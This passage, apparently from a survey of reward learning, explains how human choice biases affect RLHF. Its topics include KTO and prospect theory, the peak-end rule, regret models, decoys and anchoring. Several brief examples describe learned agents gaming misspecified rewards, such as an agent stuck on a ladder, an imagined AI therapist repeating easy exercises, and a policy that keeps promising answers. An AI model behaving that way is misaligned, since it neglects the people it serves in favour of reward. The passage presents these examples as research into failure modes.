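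A laboratory study tested whether the predictions were useful. Ten people from Stanford practised with the robot and then built one tower with each version. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the prospect robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant, but the sample was small and six of the ten had worked with the robot before.

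The robots already had the points and the odds, so they only had to predict choices from rewards. A reward learner has to infer rewards from choices, which requires the person's reference point and parameters. It can also mistake a preference for a bias. The driving study counts only fines, but a real driver who stops may also be avoiding a crash. Similarly, someone may think one extra expected point isn't worth watching a tower collapse.

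### A training loss based on prospect theory

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) assumed that people value a language model's responses as prospect theory describes, and trained the model to maximise that value rather than trying to remove a bias from people's choices. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of responses.

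KTO starts from the *implied reward* of a response:

r = log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability)

This can serve as a reward because, in the exact solution to the RLHF objective, eta × r equals the reward model's score minus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The reference point, z, is the average of r over the policy's own responses, which is the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The power curve from 1992 makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues substituted the logistic function. It too is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions. The values are

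good response: D × logistic(eta × (r − z))

bad response: U × logistic(eta × (z − r))

where D and U are the weights on good and bad responses. The loss is the average of the weight minus the value. When both weights are 1, it becomes

good response: 1 − logistic(eta × (r − z))

bad response: 1 − logistic(eta × (z − r))

Training reduces this loss by making good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. If the policy simply makes everything in the good examples more likely, the divergence z tends to rise along with r, so the loss barely falls. The policy therefore has to learn what distinguishes the good responses.

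The group compared KTO with DPO on models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. After initial training on example answers, the two methods performed similarly. Without that training, KTO did better on all three sizes of Llama, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. In a separate test, human judges compared a 7-billion-parameter model's answers with reference answers on 214 prompts, and preferred the model's answer 72.9% of the time after KTO and 62.1% after DPO. KTO also beat DPO on Llama-7B when the group discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

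### Whether human bias explains KTO's success

KTO's default settings contain no loss aversion, although the paper's abstract mentions it as a famous human bias. The weights D and U are both 1, and the logistic function is symmetrical. If eta × (r − z) rises from 0 to 1, the value of a good response rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If it falls from 0 to −1, the value falls by the same amount, to 0.27. Ethayarajh and colleagues call equal weights "loss-neutral". After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, they generally recommend giving good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving bad responses more weight.

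DPO is more loss-averse than KTO. Its loss has the same shape as the reward-model loss, which falls by 0.57 when the chosen response moves from a tie to 2 points ahead and rises by 1.43 when it moves from a tie to 2 points behind. Loss aversion therefore can't explain why KTO did better.

The group also changed KTO's loss one part at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version. The scores below are percentages on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

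| Training loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Bad responses count double (D = 0.5) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good responses count double (D = 2) | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| No flattening for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The version of KTO in the second row uses roughly the degree of loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. It does worse than the default on both tests, though slightly better on a separate coding test. Removing the reference point lowers scores by about 4 points. Removing the flattening for losses lowers them by 9 to 11 points and brings KTO close to DPO. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

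Both the reference point and the flattening come from prospect theory, so these results partly support using the theory as a source of ideas. But the flattening could help for a reason unrelated to how people value text. Suppose an annotator labels a bad response "good" by mistake, and the policy gives it a very low implied reward. DPO's loss produces the strongest updates on the examples that the policy fits worst, whereas KTO's curve is nearly flat at such low rewards, so the mistaken label has little effect under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation themselves and add that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

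"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also proves that KTO handles some contradictory labels better than DPO. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to B and β is 0.1. The best DPO policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58. If the starting model favours B by more than 58 to 1, the trained policy still favours B, whereas a KTO update moves the policy towards A. The proof assumes that KTO is loss-neutral, meaning that it weights gains and losses equally.

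Ethayarajh and colleagues make a broader argument about *human-aware losses*, which are training losses built from a non-decreasing function of the implied reward minus a reference point. The definition covers the losses of DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the default algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. In their tests, DPO and a simplified PPO matched or beat two methods outside this definition at every model size, and the differences were significant from 13 billion parameters upwards. However, the definition doesn't require loss aversion, and the four methods differ in many other ways. They also concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. A direct test would measure how people value responses and check whether a loss with that shape performs better than losses with other shapes.

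### Perceived probability

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people never see the full range of responses a language model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds probability weighting back to explain why *online* training, in which the model keeps writing new responses for scoring, usually works better than *offline* training on a fixed set of responses.

They argue that a model's own current responses are closer than other models' responses to what people think it would produce. They also prove that clipping in PPO is a limiting case of a sampling rule based on prospect theory's weights. Clipping limits how much a change in the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) can influence training, and engineers had introduced it only to keep training stable.

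Liu and colleagues then made two changes to offline training. They regularly replaced the fixed starting model in the loss with a recent copy of the policy and limited each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. On an instruction-following test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, online training had won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as offline training, and the two changes closed the gap. One version trained over six times faster than its online counterpart. On mathematics problems, a smaller model matched online training, at 59.3% correct, while collecting new responses 64 times less often.

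The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for its psychological explanation. Replacing the starting model accounted for most of the improvement, and without this step the method did no better than ordinary offline training. The step resembles a moving reference point more than a distorted probability. The method also worked on mathematics, where a program can check the answers and nobody's perception affects the reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reasoning is still in human language. They didn't measure how people perceive a model's probabilities but assumed that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money. They also found that the changes need good offline data. Developers may already be using the idea. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh notes that the Chinese coding model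 GLM-5 combined online training with a form of the idea.

### How large loss aversion is

The 1979 paper went four decades without a direct replication, until IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reported a successful one. The size of loss aversion is less certain than its reputation suggests. Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval of 1.820 to 2.102. Earlier reviews listed in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) found smaller coefficients. A review of 17 studies of gambles estimated 1.31, and a review of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model.

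Researchers disagree partly about what counts as loss aversion. A person may refuse a bet because of the curve of their value function or how they weight probabilities, and a simple test would measure either as loss aversion. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* controls for both and reports a coefficient of 1.25 to 1.45 for both small and large stakes. Zeif and Yechiam (2023), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, dispute that the effect exists for small amounts. David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018, quoted in van den Akker) went further and argued that current evidence doesn't show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains.

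Loss aversion also varies widely between people. In three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in total, about half were willing to take gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. With an exponent of 0.88, anyone whose loss-aversion coefficient is above about 1.09 values the bet to win 110 or lose 100 below zero, so most of the published averages predict refusal, but with different probabilities. With beta at 0.05, a person accepts 42% of the time if her coefficient is 1.31 and 16% if it is 2.25. A learner that assumed 2.25 for everyone would often overcorrect and infer that a person wants a risky option when she dislikes it for other reasons.

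### Error or preference

A system that acts on someone's behalf also has to decide whether to respect her loss aversion. One reason to treat it as an error is that it can be expensive. A person who refuses the bet a thousand times gives up an expected gain of 5,000, although accepting it every time would carry only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. Another reason is that her choice can change when her reference point moves, even if her money and her options stay the same. The woman who lost 100 in the morning takes a bet that she would have refused on a quiet day, and it's hard to see how both choices could serve her equally well.

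However, a loss may hurt more than an equal gain pleases. If so, someone who avoids losses is responding to a real consequence, and an assistant that ignored it would leave her richer but less happy. People also often have commitments, such as rent, that make losing money more harmful than failing to gain it. The American surveys found that loss aversion was more common among people with higher cognitive ability, which would be surprising if it were simply a mistake in reasoning.

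Choices alone can't show whether a person's caution is a mistake, because someone who overestimates how much a loss will hurt refuses the same bets as someone who really would be hurt that much. Kwon and colleagues' robot didn't need to tell these two people apart, since it only had to reach for the right cup. An assistant that invests someone's savings would need to, because it should correct the first person's caution and respect the second's.

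## Judging a whole episode

A bet is over in a moment, but annotators often have to judge something that takes time, such as a clip of a walking robot or a long conversation. The learner then needs a rule for combining the rewards of separate moments into a judgement of the whole. The usual rule is to add them up. A short stretch of behaviour is called a *segment*, and the sum of its rewards is its *partial return*. With beta at 1, the Boltzmann choice model becomes

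P(segment 1 over segment 2) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

Psychologists have found that people don't add up their experiences this way. Research on reward learning suggests that people also consider what else the agent could have done and what is likely to happen after the segment ends.

### The peak-end rule

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Most still found the last 30 seconds painful, but distinctly less so. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the longer one (69%, according to an unsigned web page, *Duration Neglect*).

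The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. The *peak-end rule* explains the choice. People remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and its length has little effect. According to *From Experience to Memory*, the rule came from another 1993 experiment, in which people watched short, plotless film clips and moved a slider to show how they felt. A weighted average of their strongest and final feelings best predicted how they rated the clip afterwards.

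Later research supports the rule only in part. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, the average, peak and final discomfort during a demanding mental task each helped to predict how much discomfort people remembered, but the total did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes two limits. The effect of the peak and the end weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the experience. Also, when people in three national samples evaluated a whole day, their average feeling predicted their answers best and the end hardly mattered. The rule therefore seems to fit short, intense episodes that people judge soon afterwards. Annotators judge soon afterwards, but they seldom feel anything as intense as cold-water pain.

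A learner that assumes partial return would attribute the 69% to the last 30 seconds, because the first 60 seconds are the same in both trials and cancel out. Since logistic(0.8) is 0.69, it would give those 30 seconds a total reward of +0.8, or about 0.027 per second, and so infer that people enjoy mildly painful water. An assistant trained on this reward would keep the hand in the water as long as possible, because an hour there would add 96 units of reward.

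A learner that assumed people judge an episode by averaging its worst and last moments would avoid this conclusion. It would infer only that the milder water is 1.6 units better than the colder water, and would need a comparison with keeping the hand dry to learn whether either is pleasant.

The next table shows the two trials' scores under different rules, assuming each second causes 8 units of discomfort in the colder water and 6 in the milder water.

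| Rule | 60-second trial | 90-second trial | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −480 | −660 | shorter |
| Average of worst and last moments | −8 | −7 | longer |
| Sum that discounts each earlier second by a further 10% | −80 | −61 | longer |

Myopic, one of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref*, uses the last rule. It makes the same choice as most people because the first minute has almost no weight in its score by the end. But it gives no extra weight to the worst moment, so brief agony early in a long clip would hardly count.

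Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, discuss several alternatives to partial return, but not the peak-end rule. The closest is a model by Changyeon Kim and colleagues that gives different moments different weights, which could in principle favour the peak and the end.

Many reward-learning experiments avoid part of the problem by comparing segments of equal length, since the sum and the average then rank them the same way. The order of events can still mislead the learner. A clip that ends with its worst moment may seem worse to the person judging than one that starts with its worst moment, even when their partial returns are equal.

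The people in the experiment may not have chosen wrongly. The longer trial involves more pain in total but leaves a better memory, and that memory also affects them afterward. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* discusses the ethics of using this effect on patients. Whether or not the people chose wrongly, a learner would be wrong to infer that mild pain is pleasant.

### Judging decisions by regret

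Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best decisions available. Let V(state) be the most reward that an agent could still expect to earn from a given state. If chance plays no part, then

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

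Suppose a vehicle is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1, so V(start) is −5. In the first segment it moves two steps towards the goal, and in the second it moves two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But V(end) is −3 in the first segment and −7 in the second. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

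When chance is involved, the model scores each action by its expected result. Q(state, action) is the reward an agent can expect if it takes the action and then behaves optimally, and V(state) is the reward it can expect if it behaves optimally from that state onward. The regret of a segment is the sum of V(state) − Q(state, action) over its steps. Someone who buys a bad lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but the purchase still adds to the segment's regret.

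Knox and colleagues tested the model on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The workers drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who hadn't understood the game, 1,812 comparisons by 50 people remained.

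The regret model predicted these choices modestly better than partial return or a coin toss, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 and 0.69. This means it gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for the coin. In a more direct test, which held constant the difference in partial return between the two routes, people still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

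The group also trained policies on the comparisons. With plenty of data, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with small samples the regret model did so more often. The group had collected extra comparisons to improve the partial return model's performance, and without them that model led to worse results than driving at random.

These people had learned the true rewards in dollars, and the game was small enough for a computer to calculate V exactly. Ordinary annotators have neither advantage, but the regret model assumes that they can recognise a good decision. The game's players often couldn't work out the best route, so the model tolerates some error in recognising good decisions.

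### What a learner can recover from comparisons

Knox and colleagues also proved that the regret model is *identifiable*. That means that if people followed it exactly and compared every pair of segments infinitely many times, a learner could find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds because regret is never negative and is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal, so the segments that people rank highest show which actions are optimal.

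Partial return has no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. Someone who always chooses the higher partial return ranks winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so her choices can't show which action is better. Random errors in her choices would help by revealing the size of the prize.

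Adding the same constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy without changing how equally long segments compare by partial return, and noise doesn't help with this problem. If the reward for each step is −1, the best policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible. If we add 2, so that the reward for each step is 1, the best policy avoids the goal forever.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

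The standard learner assumes partial return even when people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what it learns in that case. It looks for a number for each action such that the sums explain people's choices, and the number that fits is the *advantage*:

advantage = Q(state, action) − V(state)

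The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed.

An exact advantage function does little harm when used as a reward. The highest possible total is 0, and an agent can reach it only by taking the best action at every step. Training also tends to be faster, because each score immediately shows whether the action was good. This may explain why the standard method works well despite its poor account of human choice.

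But a learned advantage function is only approximate, and the comparisons again do not determine its constant. In the five-step example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the learned advantages are both 1.1 too high, at 1.1 and −0.9. Walking straight to the goal then earns 5.5. Stepping forwards and back earns only 0.2 each time, but the agent can earn more in total by repeating it forever, so it never reaches the goal. If the learned advantages are too low, the agent looks for the quickest way to end the task, even when it should carry on.

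Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the better agent was the one the explanation predicted. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of finished segments reduced the error in the constant but didn't remove it. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since a constant doesn't affect which action scores highest.

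### Means scored as ends

The damage can be worse if the learner attaches its scores to situations instead of actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that treats her choice as a matter of taste will cook more vegetables.

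In this model, a person scores a segment by its partial return plus V(end), the future reward she anticipates. The learner assumes that she counts only the partial return and that each state has a fixed reward. If she compares single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the reward learned for each state is its V plus a constant. The learner therefore rewards an agent for being in a promising state, even if the anticipated reward never arrives. An advantage function doesn't have this effect, because it treats waiting in a promising state as a mistake.

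Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, e, of reaching an intermediate state that costs 1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth M and sends it back to the common state. With e at 0.01 and M at 100, an agent that always moves on earns an average of

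0.01 × (100 − 1) / 1.02 = 0.97 per step

Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is +5 instead of −1. Staying there earns a learned reward of 5 per step, whereas moving on earns an average of only 1.03, because the agent then waits so long in the common state. The trained agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. This happens whenever the learned reward for the intermediate state is above 0.99, about 1% of the reward for the goal.

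Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value leads to this result if M is large enough and e is small enough. The proof covers only the three-state example. They expect a similar problem wherever an agent can't visit the rewarding states often but can stay in unrewarding states that are promising.

Some evidence comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on human feedback in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A learner might reward each short success. The system could then earn more reward by repeating the first exercise forever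 than by curing the patient, who would stop coming. A developer would notice and fix this case, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

The annotators in these examples have made no mistake. A person who prefers a clip of an agent near the key is right that the agent is doing well. The bias arises because the learner treats her judgement about the future as a judgement about the present. If she has a false belief about what leads to what, the learned reward includes that too.

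### Training the annotators

Developers can reduce misspecification by changing the choice model, or they can try to make people choose the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach with the delivery game, aiming to change how people turned the rewards into choices without changing the rewards themselves.

In one experiment, researchers displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. This isn't practical in real projects because it requires the true reward function. In another experiment, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. In a follow-up, they taught people in the delivery game and then tested them in a space game with different rewards.

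The easiest intervention was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, which path reflected better decision-making. They repeated this in a game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. There they also asked which path people would prefer to start with, to encourage them to judge by *change in expected return*. This equals partial return + V(end) − V(start) and, unlike regret, gives credit for good luck.

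| Intervention | Target | People, treated and control | Shift in choices towards the target | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | better |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | better |
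| Training in another game | Partial return | 10, 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | better |
| Training in another game | Regret | 10, 10 | none | better |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | small, p < 0.05 | better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | not significant | better |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | not significant | better |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | not significant | mixed |

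Showing people the quantity and training them in the same game both clearly affected their choices. The new questions had small effects at best. The question about which path to start with moved people significantly towards regret, which was not its target.

People trained in partial return learned to follow that model, yet the reward function learned from their choices became worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. If they are right, training people to follow a choice model helps only when a learner can recover the right policy from choices that fit the model.

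Regret training did not carry over to the space game. The group suspects that calculating regret tired people, since those trained in it reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. This supports the idea that people naturally judge by regret.

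The evidence in the last column is weaker than the evidence on choices because it comes from looking at performance curves, without significance tests. Most of the groups also had only nine or ten people. Each person gave dozens of answers, but fifty answers from each of ten people tell us less about the population than one answer from each of five hundred people.

### Beliefs about the agent's ability

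The regret model assumes that the agent will act optimally after the segment ends, but annotators may doubt this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. The paper's model keeps the formula for regret but replaces the optimal policy with the one the annotator expects the agent to follow.

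To test whether such beliefs matter, researchers showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal driving clips, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. The analysis used 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

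People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who had seen the crashes was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study shows that beliefs can affect choices, but not how much they do in ordinary annotation.

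Dandekar and colleagues argue that the ideal annotator would judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, and they tested this with simulated annotators in a grid world with cliffs. An agent that never slipped earned 7.92 when the annotator knew this, and between 1.71 and 3.49 when the annotator thought it was clumsy. An agent that moved at random half the time earned −7.36 with an accurate annotator and −8.45 with one who expected perfection. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which earned more with an annotator who expected perfection (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

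They advise developers to tell annotators about an agent's known limits, or to show them recordings of its current behaviour during training. The recordings should be representative, because developers could otherwise get whatever labels they wanted by hiding the agent's failures.

### From grid worlds to language models

Most of this evidence comes from small grids and driving clips, and much of it doesn't apply directly to the usual training of language models. Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so V(start) cancels out, and each response counts as a single action. Training the policy to produce high-scoring responses is the right way to use an advantage function, so, as Knox and colleagues point out, the same code works whether people judge by partial return or by regret. Under partial return, though, developers have to assume that a response's effect on the rest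 of the conversation doesn't matter.

The difference matters when a system adds up scores over many turns. An annotator may prefer a response because it promises a solution in the next message. If every such response earns a reward, the policy could learn to keep promising, like the imaginary therapist. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, comparisons of multi-turn interactions were not yet widely used in training. They expect their methods to be most useful for longer tasks of this kind.

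These experiments did not measure how annotators judge long conversations with a language model. Regret would be hard to teach for conversations because no one can calculate the best possible continuation. The peak-end rule may matter less for text than for pain, since an annotator can reread the beginning before answering. Changing the question is the easiest intervention to transfer to language models, but it had the weakest effects on people's choices in the grid worlds.

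## Answers that depend on how the question is put

In the delivery game, people knew what every outcome was worth in dollars, and rewording the question hardly changed their choices. Annotators rarely have such figures. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people facing an unfamiliar decision often have no ready preference to report, and instead form one as they answer, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This is called *preference construction*. If it happens during annotation, two ways of asking the same question can produce different preferences, and a learner that ignores how the developer asked will attribute the difference to the options.

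### Choosing, pricing and anchoring

In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between bets and, in a separate task, put a price on each bet. One pair was

safe bet: 99% chance of winning $4, 1% chance of losing $1

long shot: 33% chance of winning $16, 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when naming a price, and more on the chance of winning when choosing.

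This *preference reversal* violates the assumption that every kind of feedback reveals the same reward function. A learner trained on choices would rank the safe bet higher, but one trained on prices would rank it lower. If a developer pooled the two, the learner would treat the contradiction as random error, and its ranking would depend on how many answers of each kind the developer collected.

An earlier question can also affect a later answer. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average, compared with about $16 for the 20% with the lowest. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a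 trackball. In another experiment, people heard an annoying noise and considered listening to it again for either 10 or 50 cents. Those who had considered 50 cents later asked for more money to hear the noise, but both groups asked for more when it would last longer.

Ariely and colleagues called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*, because an arbitrary number sets the general level of people's prices while the differences between their prices remain sensible. The prices are path-dependent, so they break the static-preference assumption. Each person's answers were consistent with one another, so a developer could not find the problem by checking for consistency. Comparisons between two products would have been safer, since the anchor did not change the order of the products. Ratings on a scale are more vulnerable to anchoring, because the first few responses an annotator reads may set her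 idea of an average score.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran similar experiments in 2012 and found only weak anchoring. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

### Decoys

In the *decoy effect*, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated in 1982, people choose option A over option B more often when they also see a decoy that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. For example, A might be a short, accurate answer, B a longer and more thorough one, and the decoy a short answer with a mistake in it.

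Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B when they see only those two. When they also see a worse copy of A, nobody picks the copy, but A now beats B by 60 to 40. With beta at 1, the Boltzmann choice model turns these results into reward gaps as follows:

A and B alone: log(50 / 50) = 0

with the worse copy of A: log(60 / 40) = 0.41

A learner trained only on the displays with the decoy infers that A is worth 0.41 more than B, although annotators who compared the two directly were indifferent. If half the data came from each kind of display, choices would split 55 to 45 in favor of A, and the learned gap would be 0.20. Policy training then magnifies the error. With eta at 0.1 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy would produce A 98% of the time using the decoy data alone and 88% using the mixed data.

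The decoy effect breaks Luce's axiom, which requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever else is available. It also breaks a weaker rule called *regularity*, under which adding an option can't increase an existing option's share of choices. Any model in which people pick their highest-ranked option obeys regularity, even if rankings differ between people or change randomly from moment to moment. A person who picks A out of three options must rank it above B, so she would also have picked it out of two. Modeling several types of annotator therefore can't explain the decoy effect. The model by Bobu and colleagues can't explain it either, because in that model a similar option takes share away from A instead of adding to it.

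Annotators in ordinary RLHF compare two responses at a time, so there is no third response to act as a decoy. Some projects show more, and the labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine at once. Responses from a single language model are often similar but differ in quality, so a worse response could act as a decoy for a better one that resembles it. It is unclear whether decoys matter much for text. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the decoy effect appeared when numbers described the options but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of them.

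### Duplicates and third options

Extra options can mislead the learner even when they don't affect anyone's judgement. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that human preferences for text can't satisfy Luce's axiom because almost any message has near-equivalents. Its example is the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 tends to answer concisely, while GPT-4 tends to add information.

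Suppose 70% of annotators prefer informative answers and 30% prefer concise ones. If they compare one answer of each style, the learner scores the informative answer 0.85 higher. Now suppose they choose among one concise answer and three nearly identical informative ones. Those who prefer informative answers split their choices among the three, so each gets about 23%, while the concise answer gets 30%. The learner fits its scores to these shares, so it scores the concise answer 0.25 higher than each informative one. With these four answers, the concise one scores highest whenever more than a quarter of annotators prefer the concise style.

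Xu and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained reward models on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With pairs, the reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher. When annotators saw one answer from GPT-3.5 alongside three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, even though a large majority of the annotators preferred GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary RLHF with pairs, and they mainly warn developers who change the format or the algorithm. Two alternative training algorithms, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, behaved badly even on ordinary pairs.

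Pairs don't remove the problem completely, because a response's score also depends on what the dataset compares it with. When every pair of options appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their total number of wins. Suppose each pair appears 100 times, with these made-up results:

B beats R by 60 to 40

R beats G by 90 to 10

B beats G by 60 to 40

R has 130 wins in total and B has 120, so the learner ranks R first, although most people prefer B to R. If we removed G from the dataset, the learner would rank B first. Training can magnify such a change. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which adding G to a dataset of only R and B took the policy trained by RLHF from almost never producing R to almost always producing it.

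### Options the person never considered

People sometimes choose from fewer options than the learner thinks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging and doesn't mind paying more for fewer peanuts.

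Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two theories, that the flashy pack is worth 2 units more to her than the plain one and that it is worth 2 units less. With beta at 1, one purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability of the first theory to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%. But she would have bought the only pack she saw under either theory, so the probability should have stayed at 50%.

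Freedman and colleagues studied such mismatches in simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those she could choose, and a robot inferred her rewards while assuming she had chosen from a different set. They ran 24 trials for each of five types of mismatch. For every type, the robot lost no reward in the median trial, because the mismatch hadn't shifted its beliefs enough to change its route.

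They also proved that some mismatches do no harm on average. This holds when the person would give the same demonstration from either set of options. For every case in which the robot's mistake hurts, swapping the two sets gives a case in which the opposite mistake helps by the same amount, so the gains and losses cancel out if both mistakes are equally likely. The worst results came when the robot had overlooked some of the person's options and the best route was one that only the robot considered. The loss could then be about ten times the largest loss when only one of these conditions held.

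In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they thought "goal" meant the end of the task. She therefore overlooked a route that avoided the lava and demonstrated a long one that crossed some of it. The robot inferred badly wrong rewards from this demonstration.

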